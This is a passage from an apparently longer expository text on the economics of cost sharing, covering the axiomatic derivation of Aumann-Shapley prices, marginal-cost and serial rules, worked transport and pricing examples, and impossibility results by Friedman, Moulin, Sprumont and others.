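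Additivity follows from separability and aggregation. Suppose that *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of labour and *h* the cost of materials. Each good can be treated as a bundle of two components, one responsible only for labour costs and the other only for materials costs. By separability, the price of the first component depends only on *g* and the price of the second only on *h*. By aggregation, the price of the good is the sum of the two. Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore reject one of these two conditions. Young characterised the same prices without additivity, using symmetry and an incentive condition like the one he used for the Shapley value.

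### Samet and Tauman's proof

Samet and Tauman use the cost-sharing axiom only in the last step of their proof, so the reader can see what the other four axioms imply without it.

They begin with a firm that makes one unit of a single good. Its marginal cost *f*′ is a continuous curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and every such curve belongs to exactly one cost function with *f*(0) = 0. A price rule therefore turns each marginal-cost curve into a number, *p*(*f*, 1). By additivity, the number for a sum of two curves is the sum of their numbers. By positivity, a curve that is nowhere negative has a number that is not negative. These two properties make the price a positive linear functional of the curve, and by the Riesz representation theorem every such functional is a weighted integral:

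$$p(f,1)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,d\mu(t).$$

Here μ is a non-negative measure on the interval, and only one measure fits a given price rule. It weights the stages of production. If most of the weight lies near *t* = 1, the price depends mainly on the cost of the last units. The formula extends to any quantity *a* by treating *a* kilograms as one large unit. The price per kilogram is then the integral of *f*′(*ta*) with the same weights.

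The next step brings in several goods through a special kind of cost function, a power of a weighted sum. Take *f*(*x*, *y*) = (2*x* + 3*y*)⁴. One unit of *x* has the same effect on cost as two units of some underlying good *z* with the cost function *z*⁴, and one unit of *y* has the same effect as three. By rescaling and consistency, *x* must cost twice as much as *z* and *y* three times as much. The formula for one good gives the price of *z*, so the price of *x* is

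$$p_x=2\int_0^1 4\bigl(t(2a_x+3a_y)\bigr)^3\,d\mu(t)=\int_0^1\partial_x f(ta)\,d\mu(t).$$

The straight line from zero to *a* has now appeared.

Every polynomial that is zero at the origin is a combination of such powers. For instance, *xy* = ½[(*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²]. Additivity therefore extends the formula to all these polynomials. Samet and Tauman handle terms such as *x*², in which one good has zero weight, separately, as limits of powers with small positive weights.

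The last extension is from polynomials to continuously differentiable functions. On the box between 0 and *a*, a polynomial can approximate any such function as closely as one likes, in both its values and its partial derivatives. The prices for the two functions must then be close too. Suppose the partial derivatives of the error *e* all lie between −ε and ε. Then ε(*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) + *e* and ε(*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *e* never fall as output rises. By positivity and additivity, the prices for *e* are at most ε times a constant in absolute value, so they tend to zero as the approximation improves.

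Without cost sharing, then, the axioms allow exactly the rules of the form

$$p_i(f,a)=\int_0^1\partial_i f(ta)\,d\mu(t),$$

with one measure μ for all goods and all cost functions. Tauman's survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988) traces this result to work in game theory by Dubey, Neyman and Weber, who had studied values without the efficiency axiom.

Cost sharing now determines μ. For one unit of a single good, it requires the price to equal *f*(1), which is the ordinary integral of *f*′ from 0 to 1. The weighted and ordinary integrals must therefore be equal for every continuous curve, which is true only if μ is uniform, with equal weight on every stage of production.

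Consistency and rescaling therefore lead to the straight line without cost sharing, which only sets the weights. Cost sharing can even be weakened to require only that firms with a single product break even, because any rule that meets this requirement and the other four axioms also makes firms with many products break even.

### Marginal-cost prices

If μ puts all its weight on *t* = 1, the price of each good is its marginal cost at the actual output, so marginal-cost prices satisfy the same four axioms as Aumann-Shapley prices. The two rules differ only in how they weight the stages of production.

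Samet and Tauman single out marginal-cost prices by strengthening positivity. Their stronger axiom rules out negative prices whenever the cost *f* is non-decreasing at outputs close to *a*, even if it decreases at lower outputs. If *f* is constant near *a*, neither *f* nor −*f* decreases there, so neither can have a negative price. By additivity, the prices for −*f* are the negatives of the prices for *f*, so every price must be zero.

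To see what this does to the weights, take one unit of a good whose marginal cost is 1 until output reaches 1 − ε and then drops to zero shortly before output reaches 1. Its cost is constant at the end, so its price is zero. But the price is also a weighted integral of the marginal cost, and it cannot be less than the weight that μ gives to the stages up to 1 − ε. That weight must be zero, however small ε is. All the weight lies at *t* = 1, and the price rule is

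$$p_i(f,a)=c\,\partial_i f(a),\qquad c\ge 0 .$$

The constant *c* equals 1 if a good that always costs 1 per unit to make also has a price of 1.

The good in this proof costs nearly 1 to produce and brings in no revenue, so the stronger axiom is incompatible with cost sharing. The two rules differ on whether a price should reflect only the cost of slightly more output or should also recover the cost of the output already produced.

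Mirman, Tauman and Zang give an example of dividing a profit between two inputs when the last unit of one is very unrepresentative. A firm has 101 units of each input. A unit of the first earns 100 dollars by itself. A unit of the second earns 200 dollars when combined with half a unit of the first, but the firm can sell only 100 units of this combined product, and any further unit of the second input earns 10 dollars. The firm's maximum profit is 25,110 dollars. Each of the first 100 units of the second input adds 150 dollars to the profit, because the half unit of the first input it uses would have earned 50 dollars by itself. The last unit adds 10 dollars. If every unit is valued at the marginal value of its input when all 101 units of each are used, the values are 100 and 10 dollars a unit, which account for only 11,110 dollars. The Aumann-Shapley values are 100 and 148.61 dollars a unit,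 which account for the full profit.

Aumann-Shapley prices equal marginal-cost prices in the case Aumann and Shapley studied, where the cost function is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that multiplying all quantities by *t* multiplies the cost by *t*. If it multiplies the cost by *t*<sup>*k*</sup> instead, the marginal costs at a fraction *t* of the final quantities are *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup> times their final level. Averaging these over *t* from 0 to 1 gives Aumann-Shapley prices that are 1/*k* times the marginal-cost prices. When the cost is the square root of total demand, *k* is ½, so the Aumann-Shapley price is double the marginal cost.

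*Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions* (2002) proves that the five axioms, in their standard versions, permit only marginal-cost prices on the class of smooth, convex, homogeneous functions. This does not follow from the 1982 theorem, even though Aumann-Shapley prices and marginal-cost prices coincide for these functions. Each axiom applies to fewer cases on a smaller class of functions, so other rules might have satisfied all five.

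Economists who want prices to cover costs have often preferred a different correction, Ramsey pricing. Young explains that Ramsey prices maximise the benefit to consumers minus the cost of production, subject to breaking even. If the demands for the goods are independent, the gap between price and marginal cost, as a percentage of the price, is inversely proportional to the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to the price. Buyers who cannot do without a good therefore pay the largest mark-ups. Young doubts that this is fair and adds that the elasticities are hard to estimate. Aumann-Shapley prices require only the cost function and the quantities, but they ignore how much consumers value the goods.

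### Two depots and two destinations

For bulk buyers and factories alike, the cheap source of supply is often limited, and whoever uses it leaves less for the others. Samet and colleagues study this problem in transport, for example when an army supplies field units from several ammunition depots and wants to know the real cost of supplying each unit. In their numerical example, two depots hold 20 loads each and two destinations need 20 loads each. The costs per load are as follows.

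| | To destination A | To destination B |
|---|---|---|
| From depot 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From depot 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest plan supplies B from depot 1 for 300 and A from depot 2 for 20,000, a total of 20,300. The reverse plan would cost 30,200.

If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 1,000 a load and B would pay 15, even though A is cheaper to supply than B from either depot. A is supplied from the expensive depot only because supplying B from there would cost even more, which is a poor reason to charge A more.

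Another candidate is the shadow price, the amount by which the least total cost changes when demand at a destination changes by one load. If A needed one load less, the army would save a shipment costing 1,000. If B needed one load less, the army would save 15, plus 990 by using the spare load at depot 1 to supply A for 10 instead of 1,000, for a total of 1,005. Prices of 1,000 and 1,005 would bring in 40,100, which is 19,800 more than the cost. Samet and colleagues note that shadow prices recover the cost exactly at every level of demand only if the cost function is homogeneous of degree one, as it would be if every depot had unlimited supplies.

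To compute the Aumann-Shapley prices, we increase both deliveries together from 0 to 20 loads, so that each destination has received 20*t* loads at stage *t*. Until *t* = ½, the total is at most 20 loads, so depot 1 can supply everything, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B.

After *t* = ½, depot 1 has nothing left. Another load for A comes from depot 2 and costs 1,000. Another load for B is best taken from depot 1 for 15, which means that one of A's loads must now come from depot 2 and costs 990 more than before. The marginal cost for B is therefore 1,005, well below the 1,500 for a direct shipment from depot 2. Each pair of marginal costs applies over half of the line, so

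$$p_A=\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 1000=505,\qquad p_B=\tfrac12\cdot 15+\tfrac12\cdot 1005=510 .$$

A pays 10,100 and B pays 10,200, for a total of 20,300. B's price is 5 higher than A's, which is the difference in the cost of shipping to them from depot 1. Every load bears an equal share of the cost of running out of cheap supplies.

The Shapley-Shubik method gives the same charges here, but only because the two demands are equal. If A needed 10 loads instead of 20, the total cost would be 10,300. The Shapley-Shubik method would charge 505 a load at A and 262.50 at B, because it divides the joint effect equally between the destinations however many loads each needs. The Aumann-Shapley prices would be 340 a load at A and 345 at B.

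A transport cost function consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks where the cheapest plan changes, so the theorem for smooth functions does not apply. Samet and colleagues prove that the line from zero to *a* crosses these kinks at only finitely many points. The marginal costs are undefined at those points, but this does not affect their average along the line.

They also prove that the five axioms still permit no other prices on a class of functions that includes all transport costs. They enclose the cost function *f* between two sequences of polynomials. The differences between *f* and the polynomials never fall as output rises, so by positivity the prices for *f* lie between the prices for the polynomials. As the polynomials get closer to *f*, their prices converge to the averages along the line.

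The prices are also practical to compute. An algorithm follows the line, records each point where the cheapest plan changes, and weights the marginal costs on each segment by the segment's length. When it reaches *a*, it has also found the cheapest plan for the actual demand.

Prices depend on quantities, while customers choose quantities after seeing the prices. Samet and colleagues show that if supplies are sufficient and customers have fixed budgets and standard preferences, there are Aumann-Shapley prices at which customers demand exactly the quantities used to calculate those prices. Samet and colleagues recommend the prices for public monopolies that have to break even. In a market with many small producers and consumers, competition would set prices, generally at different levels.

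### Fixed costs

All these results require the cost to be zero when output is zero, but most plants cost money before they produce anything. If the total cost is *f*(*x*) plus a fixed amount *C*, its derivatives are those of *f* alone, so the diagonal formula recovers only *f*(*a*). This doesn't matter when explaining a change between two positive outputs, because *C* is the same before and after, but in cost sharing someone still has to pay *C*.

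No other formula satisfies all five axioms when there is a fixed cost. Mirman, Tauman and Zang prove this with the cost function *C* + *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and one unit of each good. By consistency, both goods have price 1 + *C*/2. But the cost is also the sum of *x*<sub>1</sub>, which depends only on good 1, and *C* + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which depends only on good 2. Adding the prices for these parts instead gives 1 for good 1 and 1 + *C* for good 2.

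The axioms can conflict even without additivity. Suppose the whole cost is a fixed amount *C*, whatever the firm produces. Consistency then requires *C* to be split equally over all units of all goods. If the firm switches from tonnes to kilograms for one good, that good has a thousand times as many units and is charged a larger share of *C*, which violates rescaling.

Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, propose two solutions. One starts from the long-run cost, the least cost of producing an output when the firm can choose its plant. Long-run cost functions generally have no fixed part, because a firm that produces nothing needs no plant, so Aumann-Shapley prices cover the long-run cost in full. They then split each price into a part that pays for the fixed cost of the existing plant and a part that pays for its variable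 cost.

For example, suppose that a plant of size *k* costs *k* to build and (*x* + 2*y*)²/*k* to run. The cheapest size is *k* = *x* + 2*y*, which makes the long-run cost 2(*x* + 2*y*). For 10 units of *x* and 5 of *y*, the best size is 20 and the total cost is 40, half fixed and half variable. The long-run prices are 2 for *x* and 4 for *y*. The diagonal formula gives prices of 1 and 2 when applied only to this plant's running cost. The remaining 1 in the price of *x* and 2 in the price of *y* bring in 10 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 20, which equals the fixed cost.

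This approach depends on the plant being the right size. If both demands fell by half, the same plant would cost 20 to build and 5 to run, but the long-run prices would bring in only 20.

When the fixed cost must be allocated directly, Mirman and colleagues change the axioms slightly and derive a rule from the new set. Some concession is necessary. A proportional mark-up, for example, raises every Aumann-Shapley price for the variable cost by the same percentage, until revenue also covers the fixed cost. If the variable cost is positive, this rule satisfies cost sharing, positivity, consistency and rescaling, but not additivity, because separate parts of the cost would need different percentages.

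### Kinks along the diagonal

The diagonal formula still worked in the transport example because the line crossed the kinks. It fails for max(*x*, *y*) with equal quantities, because the line then runs along the kink. A telephone cable has this kind of cost when one group uses it by day and another by night, since it must be large enough for the bigger group. According to Haimanko, kinks are typical of cost functions that come from choosing the cheapest combination of inputs.

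Haimanko's solution uses Mertens's value, with its small random displacements from the line. Beside the kink, the marginal costs of max(*x*, *y*) are well defined. Where *x* is slightly larger they are 1 and 0, and where *y* is slightly larger they are 0 and 1. The rule displaces the point *ta* by a tiny amount in a random direction, takes the marginal cost of each good there, and averages over all directions and all *t*:

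$$p_j(f,a)=E\left[\int_0^1 df(ta;\,aX;\,e_j)\,dt\right].$$

The expression inside the integral is the marginal cost of good *j* at a point just off *ta* in the direction of *aX*. The vector *aX* has components *a*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*X*<sub>*n*</sub>, where the *X*<sub>*i*</sub> are independent random numbers, and *E* denotes the average over them. For max(*x*, *y*) with one unit of each good, the two displacements are equally likely to be the larger, so each good has a price of ½. For smooth functions, the rule gives the ordinary Aumann-Shapley prices.

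The random numbers follow the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. This choice ensures that a product's price doesn't change if a firm records it under two names. If the quantities under the two names are *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the combined displacement is *a*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub>. For Cauchy variables, this has the same distribution as (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)*X*, the displacement of the product under a single name. Normal variables would partly cancel, so a divided product would fluctuate less than an undivided one. With three products and a cost equal to the largest of the three quantities, the divided product would be the largest less than a third of the time, and its price would fall only because it had two names.

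Haimanko proves that this is the only rule that satisfies the five axioms on either the class of convex cost functions whose marginal costs never fall when all outputs grow in proportion or the class of non-decreasing functions made of flat pieces. The proof again represents prices by a measure, which now assigns weights to directions of displacement as well as to stages of production. Consistency, symmetry and cost sharing together require the weights on directions to follow the Cauchy distribution. The rule also satisfies the axioms on the class of all convex functions, but Haimanko's theorem does not establish that it is the only rule that does so.

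The averaging gives prices at the kink, but a small change in quantity there can still shift the charges sharply. If the cost is max(*x*, *y*) and each user takes one unit, each pays 0.50. If *x* rises to 1.01, it is the larger quantity along the entire line, so its user pays the whole 1.01 and the other pays nothing. Under the Shapley-Shubik method, the same increase would change the charges only to 0.51 and 0.50.

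## Rival cost-sharing rules and the failure of monotonicity, 1992–2005

The Aumann-Shapley method can respond strangely to a change in demand even where the cost function has no kink. Suppose two users share the cost

$$f(x,y)=\frac{xy}{x+y}.$$

This cost is zero if either user wants nothing, and it never exceeds the smaller of the two demands. If each user asks for one unit, the total is 0.5 and each pays 0.25. If the user of *x* then asks for 3 units, the total rises to 0.75, but that user's Aumann-Shapley share falls to 0.1875.

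The partial derivatives are *y*²/(*x* + *y*)² and *x*²/(*x* + *y*)². Multiplying both quantities by *t* leaves these ratios the same, so they are constant along the line from zero, and the diagonal formula gives

$$z_x^{AS}=\frac{xy^2}{(x+y)^2},\qquad z_y^{AS}=\frac{x^2y}{(x+y)^2}.$$

With *y* = 1, the share of *x* is *x*/(1 + *x*)², which is 1/4 for one unit and 3/16 for three. It approaches zero as *x* grows, so a user with a very large demand pays almost nothing. When *x* rises from one to three, the user of *y* pays 9/16 instead of 1/4 for the same single unit.

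Neither demand costs anything alone, so under the Shapley-Shubik method whichever user joins second adds the whole cost. Each user pays half the total, so the share of *x* rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

The Aumann-Shapley method violates demand monotonicity here. Demand monotonicity requires that a user's share not fall when the user demands more, provided that total cost never falls as that demand rises. Because the method violates this requirement, the user of *x* could save money by ordering two useless units, even though the order raises the total cost by half.

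The share falls because the extra units lower the price of the original one. With three units of *x* for every unit of *y*, *x* is plentiful at every stage of production, and a little more of it adds little to the cost. The price per unit drops from 1/4 to 1/16, which more than offsets the tripled quantity. A Shapley-Shubik share cannot fall this way, because it is an average of terms such as *f*(*x*, 1) − *f*(0, 1), none of which can fall as *x* rises.

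The function in this example is not smooth at the origin, where its slope depends on the direction of travel, so the 1982 uniqueness theorem does not cover it. Monotonicity still fails with 0.1 added to the denominator, which makes the function smooth for all non-negative quantities. The same increase in demand then lowers the share of *x* from 0.238 to 0.209.

### Costs for which the share cannot fall

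If cost depends only on the total quantity, the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies demand monotonicity. Each user's share of the total cost equals their share of total demand, and neither that share nor the total cost falls when the user demands more. The method can therefore violate demand monotonicity only when the goods affect cost in different ways.

Redekop gave a more general reply in 1996. As Sun and Sundararajan report, he noted that Aumann-Shapley shares are monotone when the cost function is convex, so that marginal costs never fall. The reason is visible in the derivative of a user's share with respect to the user's own demand:

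$$\frac{\partial z_x^{AS}}{\partial x}=\int_0^1\partial_x f(tx,ty)\,dt+x\int_0^1 t\,\partial_{xx}f(tx,ty)\,dt .$$

The first term cannot be negative if cost never falls as *x* rises, and the second cannot be negative if the marginal cost of *x* never falls as *x* rises. Sun and Sundararajan add that the same holds for every path method that satisfies scale invariance.

This reply does not cover many of the costs that people most want to share, because users often build a joint facility for its economies of scale, which means that marginal costs fall. Convexity is not necessary for monotone shares, though. If the cost is the square root of total demand, marginal costs fall, but the Aumann-Shapley shares are still monotone because the cost depends only on the total.

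### Serial cost sharing

In 1992 a new rule offered stronger protection against other users' demands. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, considered users who draw different amounts of one good from a shared facility with decreasing returns. List the *n* users from the smallest demand, *q*<sub>1</sub>, to the largest, *q*<sub>*n*</sub>. User 1 pays 1/*n* of what it would cost to give everyone *q*<sub>1</sub>. User 2 pays the same amount plus 1/(*n* − 1) of the extra cost of raising everyone except user 1 to *q*<sub>2</sub>. The procedure continues in this way up to the largest user. In symbols, with *y*<sub>0</sub> = *Q*<sub>0</sub> = 0,

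$$y_i=y_{i-1}+\frac{C(Q_i)-C(Q_{i-1})}{n-i+1},\qquad Q_i=q_1+\dots+q_{i-1}+(n-i+1)q_i .$$

If the cost is the square of the total quantity and three users want 1, 2 and 3 units, the total cost is 36. Giving everyone 1 unit would cost 9, so user 1 pays 3. Raising the other two users to 2 units adds 16, so user 2 pays 3 + 8 = 11. User 3's last unit adds 11, so user 3 pays 11 + 11 = 22. The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods both charge the average cost of 6 per unit here, because the square of a sum consists of squares of single variables and products of two variables.

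| Demands | Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Average cost | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Serial | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |
| 1, 2, 17 | Average cost | 20 | 40 | 340 | 400 |
| 1, 2, 17 | Serial | 3 | 11 | 386 | 400 |

When user 3 asks for 17 units, average-cost pricing more than triples the other users' bills. The serial rule leaves those bills unchanged, because a user's share does not depend on the size of any demand larger than that user's own.

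Friedman and Moulin (1995) studied a version for several different goods in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1999. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, describes this version as a path along which all quantities grow from zero at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its user's demand. Each user pays the marginal costs of their own good along the path.

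For the cost function *xy*/(*x* + *y*) with demands of *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, both quantities first grow to 1, which costs each user 0.25. Then *x* grows alone from 1 to 3, and the user who demands *x* pays the remaining 0.25.

| Rule | *x* pays, demands 1 and 1 | *x* pays, demands 3 and 1 | *y* pays, demands 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
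| Serial | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The serial rule's weakness is that its shares can depend on the choice of units, because it increases all quantities "at the same speed". If the user of *x* wants 1 litre and the user of *y* wants 1 kilogram, each pays 0.25. If the supplier instead measures *x* in half-litres, the demand for *x* becomes 2, and only half of it has been met when the demand for *y* is fully met. The shares change to 0.39 and 0.11, although both users receive the same amounts as before.

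### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Friedman and Moulin took additivity and the dummy axiom for granted and examined four further axioms:

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of a good does not change the shares.
- Demand monotonicity: a user who demands more does not pay less, provided that cost never falls as that demand rises.
- Upper bound for identical goods: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, no user pays more than it would cost to serve *n* users with that same demand.
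- Average cost for identical goods: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, users pay in proportion to their demands.

Each of the three rules satisfies two of the four.

| Rule | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serial | no | yes | yes | no |

Friedman and Moulin proved that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one that satisfies scale invariance and average cost, and that the serial rule is the only one that satisfies demand monotonicity and the upper bound. The methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the random order methods, which are fixed weighted averages over the orders in which users can join. Of these, only the Shapley-Shubik method does not depend on the users' names. When Sun and Sundararajan state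 this part of the theorem, they also require that shares vary continuously as a demand approaches zero.

No other combination of the four axioms is possible. A rule that satisfies additivity and the dummy axiom cannot combine the upper bound with scale invariance or with average cost, and it cannot combine average cost with demand monotonicity. Any three of the axioms include at least one of these impossible pairs. The example with demands of 1, 2 and 17 shows the conflict between average cost and the upper bound. User 1 pays 20 at average cost, but serving three users who each demand 1 would cost only 9.

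Anyone who wants identical goods to have the same price must therefore accept the failure of monotonicity or give up either additivity or the dummy axiom. Redekop's result also limits the theorem's use, because on convex functions the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies every axiom that singles out the Shapley-Shubik method on all functions. Sun and Sundararajan point out that an analyst who already knows the function, and knows it is convex, cannot use those axioms to choose between the two methods.

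Sprumont (2010), *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, later gave a second justification for the serial rule. Its key axiom extends demand monotonicity to groups by requiring that when several users raise their demands, at least one of them does not pay less.

### Why additive rules follow paths

Friedman proved in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* that every rule satisfying additivity and the dummy axiom is either a path method or a weighted average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. The path may depend on the quantities demanded but not on the cost function. The Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial rules all belong to this family.

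The reason is easier to see when goods come in whole units. Moulin and Vohra (2003) analyse this case in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* by extending a theorem of Wang's. The possible quantities form a grid, and production moves through it one unit at a time. Any cost function that never falls as quantities rise is a sum of simple charges. Each charge is zero at some points of the grid and a fixed amount at the others, and once it applies, it still applies at any larger quantities. The way an additive method divides these charges therefore determines how it divides every such cost function.

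Moulin and Vohra show that such a rule corresponds to a flow of one unit of water from zero to the final demands, with none entering or leaving at the points in between. The amount of water on each link of the grid is the weight the rule gives to the cost of that step. Under the dummy axiom, the user whose quantity rises on that step pays for it. Any such flow is a mixture of streams that each follow a single route, and these routes are the paths.

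If one user wants two units of *x* and another wants one unit of *y*, there are only three routes. Every rule that satisfies the two axioms is defined by the weights it gives them. The table below shows the routes and weights for the cost *x*²*y*, which totals 4. The last column shows a whole-unit version of the serial rule.

| Order of production | *x* pays | Aumann-Shapley weight | Shapley-Shubik weight | Serial weight |
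|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *x*, *y* | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | 0 |
| *x*, *y*, *x* | 3 | ⅓ | 0 | ½ |
| *y*, *x*, *x* | 4 | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| Weighted average | | 2.33 | 2 | 3.5 |

The Aumann-Shapley method treats each unit as a player, so all three orders are equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik method keeps the two units of *x* together. The serial rule adds one unit for each user, in either order, before the second unit of *x*.

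A path can also describe a way to ration a supply that is too small for everyone. Moulin uses this to match each cost-sharing rule with a rationing rule. The Aumann-Shapley method matches giving everyone the same fraction of their claim. The serial rule matches giving everyone the same amount, up to their claim. The Shapley-Shubik method matches drawing a random order and meeting each claim in full while supplies last. Which path is fair therefore depends partly on which form of rationing seems fair.

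Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved the path theorem directly and used the paths to show that all three rules are consistent. Roughly, a rule is consistent if applying it again to some of the users, after the others have settled their shares, does not change the result. Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the three rules.

The dummy axiom is a choice about fairness. Moulin and Vohra contrast it with the principle that equal demands should bear equal charges, whatever they cost to meet. Post offices follow the second principle when they charge the same for rural and urban letters, but they charge more for international mail. Dividing the total cost equally among the units demanded satisfies additivity but violates the dummy axiom, because a user whose demand costs nothing to meet still has to pay.

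### Measuring a variable by its square

Scale invariance covers a switch from kilograms to tonnes, but two reasonable scales for the same quantity need not be proportional. An engineer can describe a cable by its diameter or by its cross-sectional area, which is proportional to the square of the diameter. The copper in a cable of diameter *x* and length *y* is proportional to *x*²*y*. When both variables rise from 0 to 1, the Aumann-Shapley method attributes ⅔ of the increase in *x*²*y* to *x*. If the engineer records *u* = *x*² instead, the function becomes *uy*, and the method attributes only ½ of the increase to the same change in thickness.

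The two scales give different straight lines. Halfway along the line in diameters, the cable has half its final diameter and a quarter of its final area. Halfway along the line in areas, it has half its final area and about 71% of its final diameter. The Shapley-Shubik method gives ½ with either scale, because changing the scale does not change the function's values at the corners of the box.

The choice of scale can greatly change the Aumann-Shapley answer. If the thickness *x* of the cable is recorded as *u* = *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, the function becomes *u*<sup>2/*k*</sup>*y*, and thickness receives a share of 2/(2 + *k*). This share is 0.8 for *k* = ½ and 0.25 for *k* = 6, and a suitable choice of *k* can give any share strictly between 0 and 1. Even for *xy*, where the two methods agree, recording *x*<sup>2</sup> instead of *x* lowers the variable's share from ½ to ⅓.

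According to Koster, Sprumont argued that shares should not change under any increasing transformation of a scale. This requirement is called ordinality or ordinal invariance. The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies it, but the Aumann-Shapley method and Friedman and Moulin's serial rule do not. No additive rule with the dummy axiom can satisfy both ordinal invariance and average cost for identical goods. Ordinal invariance implies scale invariance, and the only such rule that combines scale invariance with average cost for identical goods is the Aumann-Shapley method, which is not ordinally invariant.

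The Moulin-Shenker rule also extends serial cost sharing to several goods. Its path depends on the cost function, which makes the rule ordinally invariant but not additive. At each moment, the rule supplies every unsatisfied user at a speed inversely proportional to the current marginal cost of that user's good, so all their charges grow equally fast.

Suppose the cost is *x* + 2*y* + *xy* and each user wants 2 units. The marginal costs are 1 + *y* and 2 + *x*, so when *x* is twice *y*, the marginal cost of *y* is twice that of *x*. To make both users pay at the same rate, the Moulin-Shenker rule increases *x* twice as fast as *y*. At 2 units of *x* and 1 of *y*, the cost is 6, and each user has paid 3. The user of *y* then pays the remaining 4, or 7 in all. If that user wanted more, the user of *x* would still pay 3. For the original demands, the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods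 would both charge 4 to the user of *x* and 6 to the user of *y*. Koster proves that, under some regularity conditions, the Moulin-Shenker rule is the only one that satisfies scale invariance and a form of consistency in which users can settle the bill in stages.

### A defence based on merging and splitting

Yves Sprumont's case for ordinal invariance counts against the Aumann-Shapley method, but he later gave a strong argument for the method in a different setting. In *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, Sprumont (2005) assumed that goods come in whole units and that users can merge or split their accounts. He proved that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only rule that satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and No Merging or Splitting, which requires that users never profit from merging or splitting.

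Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, state the condition. If one user registers as several users with the same total demand, the new users together must pay what the original user paid, and everyone else's share must stay the same. The second requirement guards against side payments. If splitting left a user's total bill unchanged but lowered a neighbour's, the neighbour could pay the user to split.

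The earlier example with two units of *x*, one unit of *y* and a cost of *x*²*y* shows how the other rules fail. Under the Shapley-Shubik method, a single user of *x* pays 2. If two people wanted one unit of *x* each, they would pay 2.33 between them, so they could save 0.33 by opening a joint account. Under the serial rule, a single user of *x* pays 3.5 but would pay 2.33 by registering as two people. The Aumann-Shapley charge is 2.33 whether one person or two want the units of *x*.

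The theorem follows from results already described. Under the condition, every account can be split into single units without changing what any original user pays. This turns the problem into an ordinary cooperative game with one player per unit. Bahel and Trudeau note that renaming an account is a special case of splitting it, so the condition also implies that interchangeable users with equal demands pay the same. The rule is therefore efficient, additive and symmetric, and it satisfies the dummy axiom. By Shapley's theorem, the charge for each unit is its Shapley value, and adding up a user's units gives the Aumann-Shapley charge.

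Sprumont also gave a version with a condition called No Reshuffling, under which the total paid by users of perfectly substitutable goods depends only on the total they consume. *Monotonicity and the Aumann‐Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case* (2014) instead combines No Merging or Splitting with a monotonicity axiom. That axiom cannot be demand monotonicity, because the whole-unit method also violates it. For example, with the cost *xy*/(*x* + *y*) and one unit of *y*, the share of *x* falls from 0.278 to 0.271 when demand for *x* rises from 2 to 3.

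Uniqueness also depends on what the users contribute. In Bahel and Trudeau's model, a participant can lower the cost without demanding anything, as a country does when it lets a gas pipeline cross its territory. Infinitely many rules then keep users from profiting by merging or splitting their demands. Only one of the rules Bahel and Trudeau consider also keeps users from gaining by hiding part of their technology, and that rule never rewards the country for its cooperation.

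In practice, the choice between the two main rules depends on what the supplier can observe. A telephone company that cannot tell whether two accounts belong to one person has good reason to use Aumann-Shapley prices. If the company can identify its customers but cannot tell whether they need what they order, the Shapley-Shubik method is safer, because its demand monotonicity protects the company from waste.

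### Variables in place of users

Arguments about incentives apply only where people control the variables, as when a customer can open a second account or order more than they need. When the variables are prices or exchange rates, the axioms have to be justified as requirements on an explanation. This makes the case for some axioms stronger and the case for others much weaker.

The case for requiring scale invariance is much stronger in attribution problems. Users of one facility may share a natural unit, but amounts, prices and exchange rates do not. In the purchasing example, a serial path, with all three variables moving at the same numerical speed, attributes about 82 of the 86 to the price if the firm records it in cents and about 44 if the firm records it in thousands. The serial rule is therefore unsuitable for most attribution problems, although it protects small users of a shared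 facility. The principle of equal charges for equal demands also fails, because a rise of 1 in the amount and a rise of 1 in the exchange rate are not equal in any useful sense.

The axioms about identical goods apply only when variables enter the function as a sum. Sun and Sundararajan report that Friedman and Moulin considered the average cost axiom somewhat unnatural because of this limited scope. But sums are common in business data. A company may, for example, record northern and southern sales separately or as one figure. If a result depends only on total sales, this choice doesn't change the combined Aumann-Shapley attribution of the two regions, but it can change their combined Shapley-Shubik attribution, as it did for the factory's product B. Sprumont's condition is therefore still useful here, even though nobody is trying to lower a bill.

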